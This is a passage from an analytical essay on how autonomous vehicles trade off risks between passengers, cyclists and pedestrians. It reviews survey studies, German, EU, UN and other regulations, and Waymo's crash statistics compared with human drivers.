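pedestrians. Someone who valued everyone equally would switch at a fifth of the driver's risk, for instance at 10 percent when the driver's risk was 50 percent. Someone who switched at 40 percent would be counting the driver as four pedestrians. A threshold below the driver's own risk therefore shows only that the driver counted for less than five people, which is consistent with a good deal of selfishness.

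The answers also depended on what participants thought other people did. In a further experiment with 200 people, de Melo and colleagues told some of them that between 55 and 85 percent of earlier participants had chosen the wall, depending on the risk to the pedestrians, and told others that between 5 and 35 percent had. The first group chose the wall more often. Preferences measured before AVs are common may therefore shift once people see how other people's cars behave or read the results of a survey.

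### Small risks and a movable car

The gap between passengers and outsiders was smaller in Krügel and Uhl's survey on lane position, which involved a small risk instead of certain death. For each additional person in a neighbouring vehicle, participants moved an empty AV away from that vehicle by about 2.2 of the 99 steps on average, compared with 1.6 steps when they imagined themselves inside the AV.

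The difference between 2.2 and 1.6 was not statistically significant, but this does not show that there was no difference. The estimates are so imprecise that passengers could have responded just as strongly as outsiders, or much less strongly. Krügel and Uhl also controlled for the total number of deaths. A passenger in the AV would die in a collision too, so a choice between two deaths and one becomes a choice between three and two. They added scenes with an empty AV to match these totals, and again found no significant difference.

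They explain the result by comparing it to a burning building, which people are more willing to enter to save a child if they might survive than if they are certain to die. This is plausible, and it suggests that surveys about certain death exaggerate how selfish people would be about lane position. Letting people move the car also helps, because they could express a slight preference with a slight movement, whereas in the Moral Machine they had to choose which group to kill even if they only slightly preferred one.

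It is still hard to turn that movement into a weight. Suppose the chance of hitting a vehicle halves with every *h* steps of extra room. After a shift of *s* steps from the middle, the nearer vehicle is

$$2^{2s/h}$$

times as likely to be hit as the other, and a person trying to minimise weighted harm stops there if the fuller vehicle counts for that many times as much. If the chance halves every 8 steps, a shift of 8 steps means that a car with five people counts for four times as much as a car with one. If it halves every 16 steps, the same shift means that it counts for only twice as much. Krügel and Uhl told participants that the chance of a collision was "very small, but not zero". The size of the shift could therefore reflect how they pictured the danger as much as how they valued the people.

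### An ethical goal function

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, tried to turn survey answers into a formula that an AV could use. Their 89 participants, mostly students, came from a Dutch university campus. Each saw 24 of 30 written scenarios and, in each one, chose one of two actions or neither. A table described each action by its physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of life the victim had already lived, the AV's legal violations and the environmental damage. The researchers excluded two people who failed attention and consistency checks.

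The goal function has two stages. If one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the AV takes the less harmful one. Otherwise it adds up a weight for each feature of an action to get a total, *U*, and takes the action with the higher total. To estimate the weights, Gros and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, which predicts that a participant will choose action A over action B and neither with probability

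$$P(A)=\frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}+e^{U_{\text{neither}}}}$$

A computer finds the weights that make the participants' choices most probable. Severe and minor outcomes have separate weights, and a negative weight makes an action less attractive.

| Feature of the action | Weight when outcomes are severe | Weight when outcomes are minor |
|---|---|---|
| Death instead of severe injury | −1.15 | |
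| Minor injury instead of none | | −1.12 |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim not responsible for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Victim has lived very little of life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Severe legal violation by the AV | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

An AV that used these weights could make alarming choices. Suppose the car can let someone die while obeying the law, or break the law badly and leave the person severely injured but alive. The goal function penalizes death by 1.15 points more than severe injury, and the violation by 1.87 points, so the car would let the person die. It is hard to believe the participants wanted this. When Gros and colleagues asked them directly, all the participants said that an AV should always consider physical harm, and 21 percent said it should never consider legality.

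The weights may not be reliable enough for that comparison. Many were so strongly correlated that the data couldn't properly separate them, and the researchers later simplified the models from 23 and 25 parameters to about 14 each. They ran the main predictive test on these simpler models, so the test did not validate the original weights.

In that test, they divided the data into five parts, fitted the weights on four and predicted the choices in the fifth, then repeated this for each part. Excluding the few cases in which people chose neither action, the predictions were right 63.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

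No single function could have predicted the participants' choices very well, because the participants disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had chosen the two actions equally often overall and split by the same margin on every scenario, the majority would have been about 77 percent each time, and a function that always predicted the majority's choice would have been right 77 percent of the time. The model got about halfway from chance to that figure. Better statistics might close the remaining gap, but they could not account for the other 23 percent of choices, which came from people who wanted the car to do something else.

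The larger limitation is that the researchers left out delay and damage to the car. Both were on their first list of attributes, but they kept only the five that earlier participants had rated most relevant and added environmental damage. Because it omits delay, the goal function can't determine how long an AV should wait behind a cyclist. The study couldn't measure the first stage either, because no scenario offered a choice between a severe outcome and a minor one. Gros and colleagues left out such choices because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. The strict priority for avoiding severe harm is therefore their assumption, based on a pilot study with ten people, and it doesn't account for a tiny chance of a severe injury.

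They describe the function as a first step and plan to show people its decisions and the reasons for them, then revise it based on their responses. This would be a good way to find faults such as its letting people die to avoid a traffic offence.

### Asking ethicists about everyday driving

Expert judgement might be steadier than public opinion. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked professional ethicists and students to judge human drivers in everyday traffic. They used the agent, deed and consequence model, in which a moral judgement depends on the person's character, their action and its results. These correspond roughly to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism.

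In one story, a parent driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The story varies by whether the parent is caring or abusive, stops or speeds up to beat the red, and arrives on time or has a minor crash. Participants rated how morally acceptable the driver's action was from 1 to 10. The first study analysed responses from 457 ethicists, about half of whom read the stories while the others watched computer-generated videos. In the second, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. The table uses the students' personal judgements to show how many points each change added to the rating.

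| Change | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeying the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| Good outcome instead of bad | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Character had the largest effect overall, though outcomes mattered more to the ethicists who read the stories. Character's large effect may be partly due to how strongly the stories portrayed it, since one villain was violent to a stray dog while the crashes were minor. The effect of obeying traffic rules is a bigger problem for anyone trying to derive a weight, because it changed sign. Among ethicists who read the stories, those given a driver who broke a rule rated the action more highly than those given a driver who obeyed it, while the reverse was true among those who watched videos. Weights based on the written version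 would therefore reward an AV for breaking traffic rules. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but say they have no compelling explanation.

The ethicists had also completed a questionnaire, and nearly all of them fell into three groups of similar size, leaning towards virtue, duty or consequences. These leanings made no significant difference to how much character, rules or outcomes affected their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues see this as support for basing AV algorithms on shared ethical judgements.

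The result is encouraging, but it shows less agreement than it seems to. If one group rates the good driver 8 and the bad driver 5, and another rates them 5 and 2, character has the same effect in both groups even though they disagree about each driver. Something like this may have happened among the students. Their overall personal ratings differed by moral leaning, but the effects of the three components did not clearly differ. The stories were also about human drivers, and nobody's life was at stake. Ethicists who agree that it is bad to run a red light with a child in the car may still disagree about how much delay is worth a one-in-a-million risk to a cyclist.

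Rating a driver is also a different task from choosing a trajectory. An AV compares possible next moves by the same car, so a fixed fact about the driver adds the same amount to every option and does not affect the choice. Character can affect it only if it depends on the manoeuvre. Cecchini and colleagues propose looking for character in driving style, such as gentle braking or courtesy at junctions. They want to confirm their findings with people who are driving or riding in the car before recommending anything to designers. Courtesy would be reasonable to add to a cost function, but a story about an abusive parent cannot be used to work out how many seconds of delay courtesy is worth.

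### Combining many people's answers

Even if everyone answered perfectly, a designer would have to combine the answers, and an average can hide what people want. Suppose visitors to the Moral Machine spared the young in exactly three quarters of its comparisons. Every visitor might have spared the young three times out of four. Or half might always have spared the young while the other half ignored age, which would mean that half the public wants a car that ignores age. Or three quarters might always have spared the young and a quarter always the old. The average is the same in all three cases, so a designer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

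Averaging can also produce a policy that no one supports. When de Melo and colleagues calculated their average threshold, they counted participants who always chose the wall as 0 and those who always chose the pedestrians as 100. One person of each kind gives an average of 50, a rule that both would reject.

The choice of average matters too. Suppose nine people think an AV should wait up to 10 seconds behind a cyclist before passing closely, and a tenth, who cycles to work, thinks it should wait up to 5 minutes. The mean is 39 seconds and the median is 10. The cyclist's answer has no effect on the median, although the cyclist is the one in danger. It does raise the mean, but the cyclist could raise it further by exaggerating and answering an hour.

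People could vote on complete policies instead, such as squeezing past the cyclist, passing slowly or waiting, but the result would then depend on the voting rule.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Squeeze past | Pass slowly | Wait |
| 35% | Wait | Pass slowly | Squeeze past |
| 25% | Pass slowly | Wait | Squeeze past |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the car squeezes past. If the top two go to a second round, passing slowly is eliminated, its supporters switch to waiting, and waiting wins by 60 percent to 40. If every option is compared with every other in turn, passing slowly wins, beating squeezing past by 60 to 40 and waiting by 65 to 35. The voters' preferences are the same in all three cases, and each rule is a reasonable way to run an election. The voters here are people who may be hit, but a designer who uses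 voting rules to combine moral theories has the same difficulty.

The choice of whom to survey matters at least as much. In Krügel and Uhl's study, 78 percent of participants drove at least twice a week. In Gros's study, 36 percent mainly cycled and only 8 percent relied on a car. Surveys of these two groups could easily produce different weights for a cyclist's safety, even if everyone answered honestly and the statistics were flawless.

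Krügel and Uhl suggest training the driving software on the judgements of the people it affects, collected in a popular vote. They connect this to contract theories of ethics, under which one person may impose a risk on another only if the people affected have agreed to it. They also argue that human drivers may believe in leaving plenty of room but forget to when they are late, whereas software could consistently apply the principle people chose in a calmer moment.

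The second point is attractive, but the first overstates what a vote can establish. Krügel and Uhl describe the result as an aggregate consensus, yet a cyclist who voted for more room and lost has not agreed to less. A majority can legitimately set a speed limit without everyone's consent, but the justification is then democratic procedure rather than a contract, and people who keep losing would need the usual protections.

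Gros and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups whose members agree with each other and giving each subgroup its own goal function. This represents the disagreement more accurately, but a car can use only one function when it passes a cyclist. If it uses the one for the passenger's subgroup, the method is a version of the ethical knob in which the settings come from a survey.

### Deliberation instead of polling

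Awad and colleagues hoped their experiment would lead governments to organise inclusive public consultations. One form is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence, question experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Members could see a weight's effects before endorsing it. If a proposed weight on delay saved each passenger 20 seconds a day and led to four more serious injuries a year in their city, they could consider both figures and ask for a different weight. They could also hear from people who cycle on the roads in question, who would be a small fraction of the respondents in an opinion poll.

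An assembly suits this subject because people seem to lack settled views on it. Many of Gros's participants asked for more context, and some admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. An assembly would give people time to work out why their answers might change.

It would not remove the other problems. Whoever chooses the evidence can influence the result, and de Melo's experiment with reported majorities suggests that people may move towards a group's view because the group holds it. An assembly of a hundred people can also agree only on a principle, such as giving cyclists priority over convenience, and leave an engineer to choose the numerical weight. If its members decide to set the weight themselves but cannot agree on one, they will need a voting rule.

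## What laws and official guidance decide

A citizens' assembly can recommend a weight, but only a public authority can require every manufacturer to use it. Governments have settled some of the well-known questions from crash dilemmas, such as whether an AV should hit a dog to spare a person, but have decided much less about how AVs should divide small risks between people on ordinary roads.

### The German rules of 2017

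In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, including two car company executives and a bishop. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules in June 2017. The rules are guidance, not law, but Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that the government adopted a plan in August 2017 to implement them.

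Under the simplest rule, an AV in an unavoidable emergency must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew this could go wrong, since the damage might include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because existing technology could follow it, while a better rule was beyond what that technology could do.

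The commission also banned any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. This rules out both the preference for saving the young seen in surveys and a harm scale based on remaining years of life.

The commission found it harder to decide whether an AV may save the greater number. Its rules forbid "offsetting" victims against one another, but say that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Its explanation starts from a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission thought programming an AV was different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's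 risk beforehand. Programming to minimise the number of victims could therefore be acceptable if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure."

Even so, the commission refused to conclude that an AV may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ if several lives were already in immediate danger, but its members could not agree and called for more research.

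The rights of passengers are unclear too. In one of the commission's examples, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead, and can either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. The commission holds that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, but also that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't. If the children count as uninvolved, a programmer can't respect both principles. The commission calls the protection of uninvolved people fundamental, which suggests that this principle should take priority, but it leaves the case open.

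None of the rules specifies how much time a given gain in safety is worth. In a passage on whether drivers may overrule the software, the commission writes that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", and it leaves the balance between the two to be decided democratically.

### The German act of 2021

Germany later put part of this into law. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, proposed moving driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The act took effect on 28 July 2021. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that it permits driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human "technical supervisor" can intervene.

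Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid harming one of several different interests, such as a person or a parked car, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

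Section 1e gives no weights and leaves out the commission's bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing uninvolved people. "Reducing harm" could mean minimising the total, but the section doesn't specify how to add up harm to different people. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* calls the result the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. It argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights gives minimising harm a prominent role, perhaps even when this means trading some lives for others. The commission had rejected that trade, but an engineer could probably build either view into a car that complies with section 1e.

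### The European recommendations and regulation

In September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of AVs. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, who designed the Munich planner to follow them, the group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and thought no single principle was enough to distribute that risk. The group also held that no category of road user, such as cyclists, should face more risk from AVs than from conventional driving. An AV may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else. The recommendations are not binding and contain no weights, so the Munich researchers had to find their own.

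The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding. It covers fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area or on a predefined route, as well as cars that park themselves. It contains four provisions on risk to people in an emergency:

- The vehicle must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users.
- If a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, it must not weight people by personal characteristics.
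- It must not subordinate the protection of people outside to the protection of people inside.
- It "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account.

Of these rules, the provision on people outside the vehicle comes closest to setting a weight. It implies that a passenger can't be given more weight than a pedestrian, though it doesn't fix the weight of either. It would rule out an ethical knob set to favour the owner but not a car that always put its passengers last, although the German commission would object to obliging passengers to die for others.

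The provisions on vulnerability and personal characteristics can conflict. Suppose an AV must endanger either an 80-year-old or a 30-year-old, both on foot. The older person's frailty is a reason to protect them, but it is also a personal characteristic, so the AV may not be allowed to consider it. The vulnerability provision uses "should" and the personal characteristics provision uses the stronger "must", so a cautious engineer would probably ignore age and judge vulnerability by whether someone is inside a vehicle.

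The four provisions also leave a larger gap because they cover only emergency operation, which the regulation defines as a response to events that require prompt action. For normal driving, the regulation requires appropriate distances from other road users and lists avoiding traffic disruption as an example of adapting to conditions. It also requires the vehicle to give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". An AV that put this strictly above every other goal would never drive, because all driving carries some risk. The phrase must therefore allow some risk, but the regulation doesn't specify how much.

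The regulation sets a precise limit on horizontal acceleration, which must normally stay below 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers. Its only figure for deaths is in a footnote, which suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, emphasise that this is only an example. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, provided they can justify them. They choose which human-driven services to compare their vehicles with, and may count deaths per kilometre or per trip rather than per hour.

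Because the target is set per hour, it allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At one death per 10 million hours, a shuttle averaging 15 km/h would kill someone every 150 million kilometres, and a car averaging 60 km/h every 600 million. A fleet could also meet the target even if every victim were a cyclist. Ciuffo and colleagues offer no guidance on the provisions for emergencies.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the provisions on risk to life unchanged. It added requirements for automated parking so that manufacturers could eventually sell self-parking cars without the limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year. At up to 30 km/h, a self-parking car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path ahead. An absolute duty is much easier to meet at that speed because the car can usually just stop. The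 approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests, but the manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the smallest vulnerable road user that the car must detect.

### The UN, the UK, the US and China

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is a common text that other countries, including the US and China, can turn into national rules. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries objected within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

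The rules focus on how a company shows that its vehicles are safe. The manufacturer's main duties in the global version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), are to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. It must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes the central standard as freedom from unreasonable risk, with safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. None of these duties specifies how much weight to give one person's risk relative to another's.

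Even the comparison with a human driver is open to interpretation. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they applied the comparison. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal accepts different methods, including comparison with a model driver and rules about behaviour, and allows for national differences.

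The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that must aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Act doesn't specify how to share the safety improvement between passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, so any principle on this would have to come from the statement.

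The US has no federal standard for how an AV should drive, though NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first ones (Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*). States decide whether AVs may use their roads. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that a driverless car would obey traffic law except where breaking it would make its occupants or other road users safer. The rules did not specify what the car should do if breaking the law would make one group safer but endanger the other.

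China is writing a national regulation based on the UN text. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation would contain additional and more detailed provisions.

ISO 39003, a 2023 standard on the ethics of AV safety, is the least prescriptive of these documents. It lists matters for designers to consider but deliberately gives no guidance on which outcomes to prefer or how to program them, so a company could follow it with almost any weighting of outcomes.

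### One cyclist under all the rules

Suppose an AV is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow town street while a car comes the other way. It can leave the cyclist 1.8 metres of room, or move closer and leave 1.6. Braking would be worse for everybody because a van is close behind. The table gives invented risks of serious injury, in millionths.

| | 1.8 metres | 1.6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 2 | 3 |
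| AV's passenger | 3 | 1 |
| Oncoming driver | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

Moving closer cuts the total by more than a third but raises the cyclist's risk by half. The rules lead to different answers:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| German commission: pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | 1.8 metres |
| German commission: reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable | 1.6 metres, if the condition about equal benefit allows it |
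| German act: avoid and reduce harm | Probably 1.6 metres |
| EU regulation: minimise risks to occupants and other road users | 1.6 metres, but only in an emergency |
| EU regulation: consider vulnerability | Depends on how much extra the cyclist's risk counts |
| EU expert group: no category worse off than with human drivers | Depends on how safely people pass cyclists |
| UN and UK: at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Either, if that driver would be no safer |

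The commission's condition about equal benefit is difficult to apply. It can't refer to this one manoeuvre, because the cyclist's risk rises. If it refers to the general policy, the result depends on how people travel. Compared with leaving 1.8 metres, a policy of leaving 1.6 lowers the risk per encounter by 2 millionths for someone who is always in one of the cars and by 1 millionth for someone who is the cyclist a third of the time. It raises the risk by 1 millionth for someone who always cycles. Most people would benefit, though not equally, and some would lose. The comparison with vaccination fails because a vaccinated person bears the risk and also gets the protection, while someone who always cycles bears only the added risk.

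Under the EU's provision on vulnerability, an engineer might multiply the cyclist's risk by some factor *k*. The AV then stays further away if

$$2k+6<3k+2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k>4$$

The regulation gives no value for *k*, so manufacturers could plausibly comply with different values. One could set it to 1 and argue that its harm estimate already accounts for vulnerability, because the estimate is higher for a cyclist than for somebody in a car. Another could choose 5, and its cars would pass the same cyclist at 1.8 metres.

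The expert group's test applies to cyclists as a category, so it wouldn't settle this manoeuvre either. If a human driver would typically put the cyclist at a risk of 2.5 millionths, the closer pass is riskier than human driving. But the fleet could still meet the standard if it offset this by being much safer for cyclists at junctions.

The most useful number comes from ordinary traffic law. Since 2020, German law has required drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. These distances also apply to AVs, because the EU regulation requires them to follow local traffic rules. Both positions are legal in town, but on a country road the AV would have to wait for a wider gap, because neither position leaves 2 metres. The law sets the minimum distance, and whoever writes the cost function decides how much more to leave.

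### Whether vague rules are a good idea

Regulators have reasons not to set a value for *k*. The right value may depend on the place, because a city full of bicycles has different risks from a suburb where almost everyone drives. It also depends on injury models that still contain large errors. A number in a regulation is also slow to change. The German commission thought that decisions between one life and another depended too much on the situation to be standardised.

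The group that drafted the UN rules plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. If several companies try different approaches in the meantime, regulators could compare the results before choosing one.

The opposing argument is that if a regulator doesn't choose *k*, the manufacturer does, and its customers are the people inside the car. The EU regulation largely leaves this choice to the manufacturer by making it responsible for defining how much remaining risk is acceptable. The term "local choice" is then misleading, because a company could use the same value in every city without giving the residents who cycle there any say. EU countries keep the power to regulate where and how safely AVs operate, but a city can't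 object to a value of *k* that hasn't been disclosed to it.

Regulators also learn less under vague rules than defenders of those rules hope. If a fleet made 10 million passes like the one in the example, moving closer would raise serious injuries to cyclists from 20 to 30 and cut injuries to people in cars from 60 to 20. A regulator who looked only at the total would see a fall from 80 to 50. A breakdown by type of road user would show the extra injuries to cyclists, but not that the planner had caused them by moving over. The EU regulation requires AVs to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and some lane changes, but not a move of twenty centimetres within a lane.

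Disclosure could partly answer both arguments. Tsipursky proposes that manufacturers identify dangerous situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with other demands, including the safety of people outside the vehicle, and demonstrate what their vehicles would do. Regulators could give each company the cyclist case, ask which position its AV would choose, and vary the risks until the AV switched. They wouldn't need to read every line of the software, because the test would reveal the effective value of *k* even in a trained neural network that has no such number written into it. A city could then compare companies before letting them operate there, and a regulator could set a minimum once it had evidence for one.

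A company might train its car to behave well in the published cases, so the regulator would have to keep other cases secret. But the procedure wouldn't require much new bureaucracy in Europe, because manufacturers already state their acceptance criteria on the EU's application form. They could also state there how much a cyclist's risk counts compared with a passenger's.

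## Crash statistics as a measure of ethical driving

Regulators and companies mostly judge autonomous vehicles by how many crashes or injuries they have per mile compared with human drivers. Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison. Its results are convincing evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, but they show much less about how the cars trade one person's safety against another's.

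### How the comparison works

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and until June 2025 the requirement covered almost any physical contact. Human crash rates come from police records, which leave out most scrapes. Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that both sources record fairly reliably, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

The two rates also need the same unit. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would overstate the fleet's danger relative to human drivers by a factor of almost 1.8.

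Waymo compares its cars' crashes with human crashes on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and more dangerous. Crash rates also vary by time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated that people who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average local driver.

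NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments, and the reduction there is also 82 percent, so the correction probably doesn't explain the good results.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's crashes in four urban areas for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In those areas, a human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. If a fleet should have λ fatal crashes on average, its chance of having none is

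$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda}$$

Waymo had no deaths in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over that distance, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles it would be expected to have about six, and a fleet would need to have no more than one for the difference from human drivers to be statistically significant. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately, and includes them under "serious injury or worse".

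### Waymo's results

Waymo (2026) announced its latest figures in September. They cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the top three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
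|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These results count all crashes, regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved. They give no sign that Waymo protects its passengers by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk, since both groups benefited more than average.

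The results have also been stable. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2024, after 7.1 million miles, and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), also peer-reviewed, extended this to 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the current injury figures, the reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48 percent. An AV can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the car behind hits it.

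Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data don't count such vehicles either. If a cyclist falls while swerving away from a car that passes too closely, the crash isn't counted. This exclusion is fair when comparing Waymo with human drivers, but it hides one of the harms that a planner's choice of passing distance can cause.

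### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues read the reports of AV crashes from 2021 to 2024 and, instead of using Waymo's method, judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22 percent met this standard. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, and their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

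The overall reduction is well supported, but the figure for cyclists is uncertain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected for human drivers. The ratio is 1.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or more than three times as dangerous. The pedestrian figure is based on a single crash.

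Waymo's newer count of nine injury crashes with cyclists covers over five times the distance, but the 86 percent reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 0.24 such crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found only 0.05 cyclist crashes of any severity over the same distance. Against that rate, Waymo's nine crashes would be a reduction of only about a third, which could easily be due to chance. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs where fewer people presumably cycle, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Even so, the benefit to cyclists is much less certain than it appears from the 86 percent figure.

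Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, and nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the gap in how often AV crashes and human crashes cause injuries. Waymo persuasively replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are also a benefit if they replace occupied ones, although Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could cancel that benefit. At Waymo's reported injury-crash rates, this would take a very large increase in traffic, 4.6 additional Waymo miles for every human-driven mile replaced.

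Much less is known about other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the federal crash counts can't be used to compare safety without mileage, since a company that drives more has more chances to crash. An early study of San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that the driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors company, crashed at a higher rate than Waymo's. But Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

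Jang included every company by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. In the more serious rear-end crashes, AVs were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common. The ratio is similar without Waymo, but there are too few crashes to be confident. A company with a good mix could also still have a high crash rate, because the mix would be the same if it had ten times as many crashes in the same proportions.

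Jang's study shows that the data are also weak because companies write their own crash descriptions. When Jang used a language model to read these descriptions, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the AV had hit the other party. Jang therefore relied on the separately recorded points of contact.

### The average driver and the careful driver

A fleet has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human driving would. Germany's ethics commission treated this as a condition for allowing AVs on the road. Waymo clearly meets this condition where it operates, at least for injuries. The rival standard, which the UN and UK rules use, compares an AV with a competent and careful driver. It is stricter because the human average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. A headline on Streetsblog (2026) called the ordinary human standard "way too low".

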